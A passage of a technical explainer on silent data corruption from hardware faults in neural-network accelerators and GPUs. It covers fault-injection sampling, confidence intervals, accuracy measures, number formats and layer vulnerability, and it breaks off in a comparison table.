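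Greedy decoding also hides some harmful faults. Suppose a fault lowers the probability of the right token from 90% to 55%. Greedy decoding still picks that token, so the fault counts as masked, but random sampling would now pick a wrong token 45% of the time instead of 10%. When two tokens are nearly tied, greedy decoding can instead exaggerate a minor fault. If a fault changes their probabilities from 50.1% and 49.9% to 49.9% and 50.1%, the greedy output changes, but random sampling would pick each token almost as often as before.

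Another option is to accept the variation and compare success rates over many runs. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, did this for agents, language models that act by calling software tools. They ran each task 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one. On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

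This method doesn't show which runs the fault caused to fail, and it needs many tasks. For a single task with a success rate of 80%, the difference between 13 fault-free and 25 faulty runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, far more than the 4.2-point drop. However, the method captures recoveries that a token comparison would miss. In a different set of tasks, where the agents could take several steps, they recovered from up to 26% of the malformed tool calls and still finished correctly.

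### From changed answers to lost accuracy

Accuracy loss and SDC probability can differ widely because some changes cancel out. Suppose every question has one right answer, the network answers it once without a fault and once with one, and no run crashes. A fault lowers accuracy when it turns a right answer into a wrong one and raises accuracy when it does the reverse. Therefore

accuracy loss = P(right becomes wrong) − P(wrong becomes right).

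The probability that the answer changes at all is

P(right becomes wrong) + P(wrong becomes right) + P(wrong becomes a different wrong answer).

None of these probabilities can be negative, so the accuracy loss cannot exceed the probability that the answer changes, which for a classifier is the SDC-1 probability. The accuracy loss can be smaller, because thousands of answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

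Take a hypothetical classifier with four labels and 10,000 injections, one per run. Without faults, it would be right in 8,000 of the runs.

| Without the fault | With the fault | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7,820 |
| Right | Wrong | 180 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 80 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 1,880 |

The label changes in 180 + 40 + 80 = 300 runs, so the SDC-1 probability is 3%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78.6%. If at least one bit of the scores changes in 1,500 runs, including those 300, a bit-by-bit comparison gives an SDC probability of 15%. On a chip with 1,000 faults per billion hours, the SDC FIT rate would be 150 by the bit-by-bit criterion and 30 by SDC-1. Over the same billion hours, faults would make 18 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers correct, so the accuracy loss corresponds to a net increase of 14 wrong answers.

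Other published methods would give different results from the same table. For the tasks they score by accuracy, Chai and colleagues use only questions that the model reliably answers correctly without faults. In the table, faults make 180 of 8,000 such answers wrong, or 2.25%. Corrected answers cannot offset these errors because the method excludes questions that the model gets wrong without faults.

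For multiple-choice and maths questions, Sun and colleagues define an SDC as a wrong final answer in a faulty run, even if the fault-free answer was also wrong. In the example, this definition gives 2,140 SDCs, or 21.4%, although 1,960 of those answers would have been wrong without the fault. Their main results are instead reported as the accuracy with faults divided by the fault-free accuracy, which avoids this problem. In the example, that ratio is 98.25%, a relative loss of 1.75%.

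*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models, reports that compression usually changed accuracy by no more than 2%, while the share of answers that changed could be 5% or more and reached 13.6% with some methods. Compression is not a hardware fault, but in both cases answers that become right offset answers that become wrong when accuracy is calculated. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, whereas a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one in three chance of becoming right. Gains can therefore match losses only if wrong answers change more often than right ones, or if their changes favour the right option.

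Faults sometimes correct more answers than they spoil. Sun and colleagues found that faults in calculations considerably improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid false or misleading answers. Huang and colleagues also recorded a few tiny gains, such as a rise from 82.82% to 82.87% on a test of physical common sense, but they attribute fluctuations of this size to noise in extracting the answers. A near-zero change in accuracy can mean that faults rarely change answers or that they correct about as many as they spoil, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

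### Accuracy given a fault

*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) defines Resiliency Accuracy as a network's average accuracy given that a transient fault has occurred. In the example above, it is 78.6%. Like an SDC probability, it leaves out how often faults occur, but it also reflects crashes, because a run that gives no answer scores zero. The accuracy loss can therefore exceed the SDC-1 probability, but not the sum of the SDC-1 and DUE probabilities.

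The team argues that earlier estimates of this accuracy are wrong because they treat all weights and activations as equally likely to be hit by a fault. Software tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI pick a value at random, flip one of its bits and record the result. In a chip, however, faults strike flip-flops, and a value that stays in a flip-flop longer is more likely to be hit. In YOLOv3, a fault is about 60 times as likely to hit a given weight in the first convolutional layer as one in the twelfth.

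To correct for this, Tyagi and colleagues calculate the probability that a fault hits a particular value as the product of three factors:

- the share of the running time that its layer takes, estimated from the number of multiply-accumulate operations;
- the share of flip-flops that hold its type of value, such as weights or input activations;
- one divided by the number of values of that type in the layer.

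The next step is to multiply each probability by the accuracy that results from a fault in that value and add up the products. This basic version applies when all flip-flops are equally vulnerable and always in use. Other versions cover chips where this is not the case.

The correction can be large. For example, a network might have 1,000 weights in its first layer, which takes 60% of the running time, and 99,000 in its second, which takes the other 40%. A fault in a first-layer weight might lower accuracy from 80% to 70%, and one in a second-layer weight might lower it to 79%. If a tool picks weights uniformly, only 1% of its injections land in the first layer, and the average accuracy is 78.9%. With the corrected probabilities, 60% of faults land in the first layer, and the average is 73.6%.

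The team checked its probabilities against detailed circuit simulations of an accelerator, including 2.6 billion fault injections that covered every bit of every flip-flop in every cycle of one small layer. The calculated and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998. The check on Resiliency Accuracy itself used only two networks and 20 images. The estimates were 92.4% for CifarNet and 87.0% for ResNet-18, compared with 93.1% and 88.4% in the simulations. These estimates account for idle flip-flops. Assuming full use lowered the estimates to 89.0% and 82.8%, because the networks used only 26% and 37% of the hardware's capacity.

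With uniform software injection, AlexNet lost 0.7% of its accuracy and YOLOv3 lost 1.2 points of average precision. The corrected losses were 11.4% for AlexNet, 8.2% for YOLOv3 and 12.0% for MobileNet. Most of this gap comes from control flip-flops, which generate memory addresses and direct the flow of data. The software tools leave them out because they hold no weights or activations. A fault in a flip-flop that controls the whole chip usually causes a crash. Flip-flops of this kind make up 11.3% of all flip-flops in NVDLA, one of the two accelerators tested. If every fault in them caused a crash, they could produce a loss of about this size on their own.

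When the team left these flip-flops out, the corrected accuracy was slightly higher than the old estimate for every network. In the software tools, a corrupted weight affects every output that depends on it, but in the chip a flip-flop supplies the weight for only a limited number of calculations before loading another value. The unequal probabilities still matter once control faults are included, because treating every site as equally likely overrepresents those faults and overstates the loss of accuracy.

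The 11.4% is therefore mostly the wrong figure for silent errors, because a crash is a DUE. It is also of little use for chips with unprotected buffers, because the team injected faults only into flip-flops and assumed that ECC or parity protected the larger memories.

Tyagi and colleagues also used Resiliency Accuracy to guide an automated search for network designs. The four best designs scored 9.0% higher on average than those from a search guided by the old estimate, although the team judged both groups by its own corrected measure. The team then calculated FIT rates for ten networks from the search, counting a fault as a failure if accuracy over the test set fell by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 20%, networks with a higher Resiliency Accuracy nearly always had a lower FIT rate (a correlation of −0.90). At 40%, the correlation was only −0.53. Accuracy losses below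 40% lower the Resiliency Accuracy but don't count as failures at that threshold, so a network with many of them can still have a low FIT rate.

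## How is SDC probability measured by injecting faults?

At the raw fault rate that Li and colleagues assumed, a bit flips in the buffers of their Eyeriss chip about once in 485 years. Nobody can wait for enough flips to estimate a probability, so researchers cause the faults themselves. For an image classifier, a typical fault-injection campaign goes as follows:

1. Run the network on an image without a fault and save the output.
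2. Choose a bit and a moment at random, for example one bit of a weight while the chip computes the third layer.
3. Run the network on the same image again and flip that bit at that moment.
4. Compare the new output with the saved one and record the run as masked, an SDC or a DUE.
5. Restore the correct value and start again with another fault, thousands of times.
6. Divide the number of SDCs by the number of runs.

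Li and colleagues injected faults in a modified version of Tiny-CNN, an open-source program that runs neural networks. They matched each line of its code to a part of the accelerator, so that corrupting a variable simulated a bit flip in a particular latch or buffer. Like most teams, they injected one fault per run, because two particles are very unlikely to strike during the same inference.

### How many runs are enough?

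If every run has the same probability *p* of ending in an SDC, the number of SDCs in *n* runs follows a binomial distribution. With *k* SDCs, the estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*k*/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

with *k*/*n* standing in for the unknown *p* under the root. For 30 SDCs in 3,000 runs, this gives 1% ± 0.36 percentage points, or 0.64% to 1.36%. If the team repeated the whole campaign many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

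Turning the formula round gives the number of runs needed for a margin of *e*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, so researchers often quote that worst case. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) reports a margin of ±2.35 percentage points at 99% confidence, also for 3,000 injections. The formula gives this margin when *p* is 50% and 2.58 replaces 1.96.

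As the SDC probability *p* gets smaller, the margin of error for a given number of runs shrinks in percentage points but grows relative to *p*. Estimating *p* to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence takes enough runs to produce about 384 SDCs, which is about 38,000 runs if *p* is 1% and 384,000 if it is 0.1%. The number of possible faults hardly affects precision, so a random sample of 3,000 is as precise for a network with ten billion fault sites as for one with ten million.

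A component whose true SDC probability is 0.1% produces three SDCs on average in 3,000 runs, but the chance of seeing none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that sees no SDCs in 3,000 runs therefore has a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%, and in general the bound after *n* runs without an SDC is about 3/*n*. The ± formula fails when there are no SDCs, because it gives zero plus or minus zero. It is also poor for small counts. For three SDCs in 3,000 runs, it gives a lower limit below zero, while an exact binomial calculation gives an interval of 0.02% to 0.29%.

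The Eyeriss results contain several such zeros. For the image registers, Li and colleagues report an SDC probability of 0.00% and a rate of 0.00 FIT for AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN. These zeros matter little only because the registers are so small. The registers have about 5 faults per billion hours, so an SDC probability of 0.1% would add only 0.005 FIT.

A larger accelerator with 100 MB of unprotected buffers and the same raw rate would have about 16,400 faults per billion hours. For this accelerator, 3,000 runs without an SDC would still be compatible with 16 FIT, which is above the automotive limit of 10. The team would need about 4,900 such runs to lower the upper bound to 10 FIT, and about 49,000 to lower it to 1. If a table reports "0.00 FIT" without the number of runs, readers can't tell which of these bounds applies.

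A confidence interval for SDC probability accounts only for random sampling error. If all the runs use the same ten images, the interval applies only to those images, however many faults researchers inject. It also applies to real faults only if the injected faults resemble them.

### Stratified sampling

Random sampling uses most of its runs on harmless faults. Suppose a network uses 16-bit numbers, and flips in one bit position cause an SDC 16% of the time while flips in the other fifteen never do. The overall SDC probability is 1%, and 3,000 random injections estimate it to within 0.36 points, as before. Putting all 3,000 injections into the dangerous position and dividing the result by 16 would reduce the margin of error to 0.08 points, which would take about 57,000 runs with random sampling.

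In stratified sampling, a team sorts the possible faults into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's SDC probability by the group's share of all faults. Large groups and groups with uncertain outcomes get the most runs. Every group needs some runs, because nobody knows beforehand which groups are harmless.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) groups faults by the value whose bit is flipped, because flipping the same bit can change one activation enormously and another hardly at all, even within the same layer. For each layer and bit position, it calculates how much the flip would change each value, which doesn't require running the network. A regression tree algorithm then divides the range of values into at most about 15 intervals, so that the changes within each interval are similar. Intervals where values often fall and the flip's effect is hard to predict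 get more injections.

They tested the method on ResNet8, a classifier small enough to try every fault in their defined set, which took 9.4 million injections. For a target margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence, their method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. Their method also had smaller errors in the most vulnerable layers. Exhaustive testing was infeasible for larger image classifiers, so they could only compare their estimates with those of other sampling methods.

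The saving depends on guessing sensibly which intervals are risky. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings of the rule that makes this guess, and 28 of them missed the target. Those 28 settings separated risky values from safe ones too sharply, which left some intervals with too few runs. The 1-point target, which applies to each combination of layer and bit position, is also too coarse to distinguish a combination with a true SDC probability of 0.1% from a harmless one.

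Another way to save runs is to train a statistical model on a few injections and use it to predict the outcomes of the rest. *Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN* reports that this took 1/3,490 as much computation as ordinary fault injection.

### Directed search

To protect a chip, an engineer needs to know which bits are dangerous, but a random sample will miss most of them. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) finds these bits with a binary search. The search relies on the fact that, in many neural network operations, increasing the input error does not decrease the output error. So if flipping a 0 to a 1 leaves the label unchanged, flipping a less significant 0 should too.

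BinFI therefore starts by flipping the middle one of a number's 0 bits. If the flip causes an SDC, all the higher 0 bits count as critical and the search moves to the lower ones. If it doesn't, the search moves to the higher ones. BinFI then searches the 1 bits separately, because flipping those moves the number in the opposite direction. A 32-bit number with twenty 0s and twelve 1s needs at most nine runs instead of 32. The proportion of bits found to be critical estimates the SDC probability.

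BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits that exhaustive testing found, with about a fifth of the computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that testing every bit in the output of a single operation of VGG16, a large image classifier, would take more than 276,525 hours for one image. Even a fifth of that is about six years, so they tested only the first 100 of more than three million values. They used only ten inputs per network.

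Some operations don't preserve order. One is a type of normalization in the original AlexNet, so BinFI was tested on a version without it. Many current language models use variants of another, the activation function Swish. BinFI's accuracy on image classifiers and steering networks may therefore not carry over to these language models.

Directed search can find dangerous situations as well as dangerous bits. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses a Bayesian model to pick moments when a simulated self-driving car is least able to compensate for a fault. The search found 561 faults that made a safe situation unsafe, while none of the random single injections caused a hazard. An exhaustive search over one class of faults would have taken 272 days. The 561 faults cannot give an SDC probability, because the search chose them for being dangerous. The random injections come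 closer to giving a probability, but a count of zero hazards still needs an upper bound.

### Where the fault goes in

Injection tools also differ in how closely they model the hardware. PyTorchFI and TensorFI work in software, corrupting values in the network itself. Injection at this level is fast. In the ResNet8 tests, the earlier statistical method ran about 28 injections per second on one GPU. However, Tyagi and colleagues found that software-level injection misses faults in the chip's control logic.

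NVBitFI, which Tsai, Hari and colleagues (2021) developed at NVIDIA, injects faults into the instructions a program executes on an ordinary GPU. A first run records those instructions. The tool then picks one at random and, in the next run, flips a bit in the register that receives its result. Chai and colleagues adapted it to language models and made 500 runs for each bit position, which gives a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is precise enough to distinguish a very dangerous bit from a harmless one, but not to rank two similar ones.

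Faults can also be injected into a model of the processor. The simulator gpuFI-4 can flip any bit in a GPU's registers, shared memory or data caches, including bits that hold nothing useful at the time. Circuit descriptions allow faults to be injected in even finer detail, into individual flip-flops and gates.

| Level | Speed | What the tester needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network values (PyTorchFI, TensorFI) | Tens of injections per second for a small network | The network and its software | Control logic, scheduling, most crashes |
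| GPU instructions (NVBitFI) | 10 machine-days for 11 programs | A real GPU and the compiled program | Idle storage, cached data that no instruction reads again |
| Processor model (gpuFI-4) | 1,258 machine-days for the same 11 programs | A detailed simulator of the chip | Arithmetic and control logic |
| Circuit description | Millions of simulator-hours for small programs | The chip's design files | Effects on a full-size network |

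The machine-day figures come from Yang and colleagues, who ran the same programs through NVBitFI and gpuFI-4 on two closely matched GPU designs. They ranked the programs by how often a fault caused an SDC, a crash or a timeout. The two tools ranked 23 of the 55 possible pairs of programs (42%) in opposite orders. For a matrix program called LUD, NVBitFI gave an SDC probability of 74%, while gpuFI-4's processor model gave one close to zero.

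Much of this disagreement arises because gpuFI-4 estimates an AVF, which includes strikes on idle storage, while NVBitFI always injects faults into values the program is using. A program that uses few registers can therefore appear robust under gpuFI-4 and fragile under NVBitFI, and both results can be correct. Yang and colleagues treat the processor model as the ground truth, but it covers only five kinds of storage, and they left out the error correction that protects most of that storage in many real GPUs.

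They also protected the programs by running every calculation three times and taking a majority vote. With this protection, faults injected with NVBitFI caused no SDCs, but faults injected in the processor model still caused some. One cause was a bit flip in a cached result that the program had finished using. No later instruction reads the result, so the hardware writes the wrong value back to memory as part of the output. NVBitFI cannot produce this fault because it only corrupts values as instructions handle them.

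The levels may agree better for modern neural networks, which were not among the 11 programs. In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues list SDC probabilities for AlexNet of 0.32% and 0.38% from faults in flip-flops and buffers, and of 0.32% and 0.8% from two campaigns that corrupted the outputs of neurons. These figures are within a factor of three of each other, but the comparison is rough because the campaigns used different number formats and images.

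Processor models are also hard to build for the newest GPUs, because manufacturers don't publish the internal designs. Chai and colleagues point out that the available simulators therefore mostly model older GPUs.

### Translating hardware faults into software errors

Accelerators are simpler than GPUs, and their designers plan which unit uses which value in each cycle. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) uses this regularity to get close to the accuracy of a circuit simulation at the speed of software. Its method, FIdelity, determines which outputs of a layer depend on a given flip-flop while it holds a wrong value. A software tool then corrupts those outputs and runs the rest of the network as usual.

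The table shows the result for a convolutional layer on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, in a version with 16 parallel multiply-accumulate units. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels.

| What the flip-flop holds | Share of flip-flops | Error to inject in software |
|---|---|---|
| Input or weight on its way to the on-chip buffer | 17.8% | Every output that uses the value |
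| Input between the buffer and the end of the multipliers | 12.5% | The same position in 16 consecutive channels |
| Weight between the buffer and the end of the multipliers | 10.3% | Up to 16 consecutive outputs in one channel |
| Partial sum or output | 48.2% | One output |
| Local control signal | 4.1% | Random values in the outputs it controls |
| Global control signal | 7.3% | Failure of the whole run |

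All 16 units receive the same input in a given cycle, so a flipped input bit corrupts 16 outputs. Each unit holds its own weight for up to 16 cycles, so the number of outputs a flipped weight bit corrupts depends on how many of those cycles remain.

To validate these rules, FIdelity injected 60,000 faults into a circuit-level simulation of NVDLA, 10,000 for each of six layers from different networks. Most had no effect on the layer's output, and 10,028 caused wrong outputs or a timeout. In all 8,262 cases where the fault was in a flip-flop that held data, the rules correctly predicted which outputs would be wrong and their exact values.

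The evidence for control signals is weaker. In the 138 cases with local control faults, FIdelity correctly identified which output the fault changed but not its new value, because it substitutes a random one. The FIdelity paper says the differences should average out over a large sample but does not show that they do. For global control signals, FIdelity assumes that every fault in an active flip-flop causes a failure, but about 9.5% of these faults were harmless in the simulation.

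He then ran 46 million software injections on five networks and calculated FIT rates with the usual formula, adjusted for how long each layer runs and how often each flip-flop is idle. The object detector YOLO had a rate of 9.5 FIT when a change of more than 10% in its precision score counted as a failure. The raw rate and the number of flip-flops imply about 50 faults per billion hours, so roughly one fault in five caused a failure. The 9.5 FIT also includes timeouts, so it is not a pure SDC rate.

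He compares this figure with a budget of 0.2 FIT, which is 2% of the 10 FIT limit because the flip-flops take up about 2% of the area of a self-driving car's chipset. The figure assumes a raw rate of 600 FIT per megabyte, or 75 per megabit. At the 20.49 FIT per megabit that Li and colleagues used for buffers, the figure would be about 2.6 FIT, still 13 times the budget. He also found that three image classifiers would still exceed 0.2 FIT if only the global control flip-flops were protected.

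### Defects at the gate level

FIdelity models temporary bit flips in flip-flops. Tung and colleagues at NVIDIA instead studied permanent faults in individual gates of a GPU cut down to two processor cores. Simulating 63 small programs took more than three million simulator-hours, or about 120 hours for each of the 25,000 SDCs.

These SDCs contained about 600 million wrong values in total, which fall into three groups:

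| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Infinity or "not a number" (the result of an undefined calculation) | 1.01% |
| Any other value | 48.31% |

The zeros came mostly from faults in control logic. Such a fault can stop a calculation from running, so the output memory keeps the zeros it held at the start. In a deployed model, that memory might instead hold results from an earlier calculation, and the fault would leave those in place.

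In the last group, fewer than 40% of the wrong values differed from the correct one in a single bit, compared with 72% to 98% in published reports on CPUs. Flips were more common in the less significant bits than in the exponent. Wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, because a GPU processes data in groups of 32 and one broken part serves several members of a group.

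All these percentages are shares of values, not of faults. An average SDC contained about 24,000 wrong values, and a single control fault could corrupt between 20% and 75% of one core's output. Control faults therefore affect the percentages far more than a defect that corrupts only a few sums. Only 1% of the wrong values were infinities or undefined values, but software that checks for them could catch more than 1% of SDCs, because one such value is enough to reveal a fault.

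### One flipped bit or several?

Most injection tools flip one bit per run, and researchers disagree about whether this is realistic. Chen and colleagues defend it by citing studies in which multi-bit flips led to similar SDC probabilities. Yang and colleagues also expect multi-bit flips to make little difference, because a particle that flips several bits flips neighbouring ones. Bires and colleagues use single flips only as a well-defined set of faults for comparing sampling methods, and make no claim that they are realistic. Tung and colleagues argue that single-bit flips misrepresent real corruption, and name PyTorchFI, NVBitFI and TensorFI among the tools that would benefit from a better fault model.

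Tung and colleagues' evidence is strong for defects, at least in small programs on this GPU. It doesn't refute the single-bit model for particle strikes, because the study simulated only permanent faults. A strike on a memory cell changes a stored bit directly, whereas a defective gate in an adder corrupts the number while the circuit is still computing it, and one wrong carry can change several bits of the sum. They also accept that bit flips in memory can be used to model transient faults.

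Neale found that a single particle strike can upset several adjacent cells. Even one flipped bit in a flip-flop can corrupt 16 outputs, according to He's analysis, and a tool that changes one activation would not reproduce that.

It is unclear whether single-bit injection overestimates or underestimates the SDC probability of a defective chip. If one bit in 16 is dangerous, a single random flip hits it 6% of the time, while four random flips hit it 25% of the time, so the single-bit model would understate the risk. But real flips mostly affect the less significant bits, which would lower the probability. Replacing one activation with zero is often harmless because most activations are close to zero, but replacing half of a layer's output may not be. Tung and colleagues didn't run whole networks, so their data don't show which effect is larger.

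A software tool could draw the type of corruption from the frequencies measured for a particular hardware unit and number format, rather than flipping a random bit, and then place the wrong values at the measured intervals. Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) had already combined circuit-level and software-level injection on GPUs in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*. Any such model covers only the parts of the chip that its builders included, whereas a particle beam isn't limited to those parts. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues, 2021) compares simulated faults with beam experiments on real GPUs.

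## Which networks and chip designs are most vulnerable?

Fault injection lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the number format or the layer a fault hits, and measure how the SDC probability changes. Li and colleagues did this in 2017 for four image classifiers and six number formats. Most faults were harmless, as many engineers had expected given how much other noise neural networks tolerate, but a few bits, layers and memories caused much of the damage. Later studies of newer networks and chips have mostly found the same pattern.

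### Number formats

A fixed-point format uses a set number of bits for the integer part of a value and the rest for the fraction. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit versions, one with 21 integer bits and one with 5. Flipping bit 30 (counting from 0), the highest integer bit in both, turns 0.5 into 1,048,576.5 in the first version and 16.5 in the second.

In CaffeNet, a fault in bit 30 caused an SDC 26.65% of the time when the number format had 21 integer bits, and 0.22% of the time when it had 5. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 adds about a million to a value in the first format, but only 16 in the second. CaffeNet's fault-free activations stayed within about 870 of zero, so a value of a million is far larger than anything the network adds to it, while a value of 16.5 is normal in most layers.

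The narrow format can't represent values beyond ±32, so it clips CaffeNet's larger activations even when there is no fault. If the fault-free run is clipped in the same way, these probabilities don't include any accuracy lost to clipping.

In floating point, flipping exponent bit *p*, counting from 0, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2^*p*, according to *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026). The common 16-bit format has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest changes the value by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The bfloat16 format is also 16 bits long but has eight exponent bits. The factor for its highest is 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit changes a value by at most half its size.

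The direction of the flip matters too. Li and colleagues found flips from 0 to 1 more dangerous than flips from 1 to 0, because most values in a network are close to zero. Numbers smaller than 2 in magnitude have a 0 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping it makes them enormous. Larger numbers have a 1 there, and the flip shrinks them almost to zero.

The table combines this arithmetic with their SDC FIT rates for the datapath, meaning the latches in the arithmetic units.

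| Format | 0.5 after its highest non-sign bit flips | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 16-bit floating point | 32,768 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 21 integer bits | 1,048,576.5 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 16.5 | 1.73 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
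| 16-bit fixed point, 5 integer bits | 16.5 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The failure rates range from 0.002 to 2.45 FIT. The format with the largest possible error is not the most vulnerable, because vulnerability also depends on how many bits can cause a large error. In 32-bit floating point, only one of the 32 possible bit flips turns 0.5 into a huge number, whereas in a fixed-point format with 21 integer bits, eleven flips would each add more than 1,000 to it.

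ConvNet hardly benefits from a narrower range. Its activations stay within ±12 and it chooses from only ten labels, so even a small error can change the top label. Li and colleagues conclude in their 2025 retrospective that the format matters more than the network. This holds for the other three networks, but in the 16-bit fixed-point format, ConvNet's rate is 420 times AlexNet's, a larger gap than any between formats. The retrospective also mislabels the two 32-bit fixed-point formats as floating-point and gives the largest difference between them as 260-fold instead of the original paper's 240-fold.

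Many newer accelerators use 8-bit integers, which limit the size of an error even more tightly. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks integers well above floating point for resilience to bit flips. The worst error grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer, but doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a floating-point number. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) supports this ranking with an experiment that used electromagnetic interference to corrupt the weights of image networks on embedded hardware. About the same share of bits flipped in every format, yet the floating-point networks lost far more accuracy than the integer ones. The interference imitated a deliberate attack, so the experiment doesn't show how often natural faults occur.

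An 8-bit accelerator still needs some wider registers, because the sum of many 8-bit products doesn't fit in 8 bits. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulated faults in the circuits of such a chip. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the label, but flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which hold the running totals, changed it up to about 25% of the time in a small fully connected network. Accumulators are more vulnerable because they have a much larger range and hold each total for longer, which gives a particle more time to hit them.

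In block floating point, which NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support, a block of numbers shares one exponent, so a single flip in that exponent rescales the whole block. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that exponent faults in the arithmetic units did much more damage in this format than in ordinary floating point. Faults in the highest fraction bits also did more damage. Numbers much smaller than the largest in their block have fractions that begin with a run of zeros, and flipping the first of ten such zeros makes a result about a thousand times larger.

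### Pooling, normalization and the last layers

In the AlexNet tests, pooling and ReLU masked an average of 84% of faults before the last layer. (The published figures for the five layers imply a simple average nearer 92%, so the 84% is probably a weighted average.) However, these operations remove few of the large positive errors, which matter most. For example, a pooling layer that receives the values 1, 3, 4 and 7 passes on only the largest, 7. If a fault changes the 1 to a 5, the output is still 7, but if the fault changes it to 40, the output is 40. ReLU likewise removes an error of any size in the negative direction but lets a large positive one through.

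Faults in AlexNet's early layers were the most likely to alter values in the last layer but the least likely to change the predicted label. An early fault can spread to many activations, but each may be off by very little, and the size of the errors mattered more than their number. About 80% of the corrupted values that led to silent data corruption lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with fewer than 10% of those that didn't.

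In AlexNet and CaffeNet, local response normalization follows each of the first two layers and acts as an extra safeguard. It divides each activation by a quantity that grows with that activation and with those at the same position in neighbouring channels. With AlexNet's original constants, a lone faulty value of 10,000 becomes about 10, and one of 1,000,000 becomes about 1. The division also shrinks the neighbouring values almost to zero, but the network can usually do without a few activations. SDC probabilities were very low in these two layers. In NiN and ConvNet, which have no such normalization, SDC probabilities were roughly the same across all convolutional layers.

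Batch normalization, which many later image networks use, doesn't provide this protection. It multiplies and shifts activations by constants fixed during training. A faulty value doesn't change those constants, so a value that was a thousand times too large is still far too large afterward.

The fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet had higher SDC probabilities than the convolutional layers. Every activation in a fully connected layer feeds every output of the next layer, so an error reaches all of them. Few or no later layers also remain to mask the error, and the last layer's outputs directly determine the ranking of the labels.

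Jonckers and colleagues found that vulnerability also depends on the network's margin for error. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, accumulator faults changed the label at most about 2.5% of the time on handwritten digits, where the network is 98.6% accurate. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where a slightly modified LeNet is 70.8% accurate, the maximum was 30%. They attribute the increase to the lower accuracy: when the top two labels have similar scores, a small error can swap them. This explanation is plausible, but the two tests used different images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

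### Data reuse and control logic

Accelerators save energy by loading a value once and using it many times, so a bit flip in a reused value can corrupt many outputs. AlexNet's third layer has 384 output channels of 13 × 13 values each and uses 3 × 3 filters. In this layer, a flip in a latch that holds a single product corrupts one output. A flip in a stored weight can corrupt all 169 outputs of one channel, and a flip in a stored input can corrupt nine positions in each of the 384 channels, or 3,456 outputs.

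How far a fault spreads depends on how long the chip keeps the faulty value. In Eyeriss, a fault in an image register affects a single row of the calculation, and one in a partial-sum register affects only the next addition. The filter memory keeps weights for longer. For NiN, that memory alone had a FIT rate of 3.9, nearly a thousand times that of the entire datapath in the same number format. Part of the gap is due to the memory's size.

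In AlexNet, a fault in the filter memory was about 20 times as likely to cause an SDC as one in the global buffer, which holds the inputs. The number of corrupted outputs can't fully explain this difference. It probably also arises because weights are usually much smaller than activations, so an error in a weight is multiplied by a larger number. If a fault adds 16 to a weight that is multiplied by an activation of 20, the result increases by 320, before any clipping. If it instead adds 16 to an activation that is multiplied by a weight of 0.01, the result increases by only 0.16.

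Li and colleagues left out the control logic, reasoning that the host processor does most of the scheduling. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, included it and injected more than two million faults per network into the circuit design of this commercial chip. The most vulnerable block was the one that directs data to and from the multipliers. The block that applies activation functions is almost the same size but was far less vulnerable, because the activation function and the rest of the network mask many of its errors. Designers therefore can't rank the vulnerability of a chip's parts by area alone.

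They also estimated the effect of particles that strike the logic gates between flip-flops, which Li and colleagues had excluded because they considered the gates much less sensitive. Every block looked less reliable once they counted these strikes.

### Why the published probabilities are hard to compare

In their retrospective, Li and colleagues collect the silent data corruption probabilities that several studies found for image networks. Nearly all are between 0.1% and 1.6%.

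| Network | Number format | Where the faults went | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 32-bit, 16-bit floating point | Flip-flops and memories | 1.62%, 0.28% |
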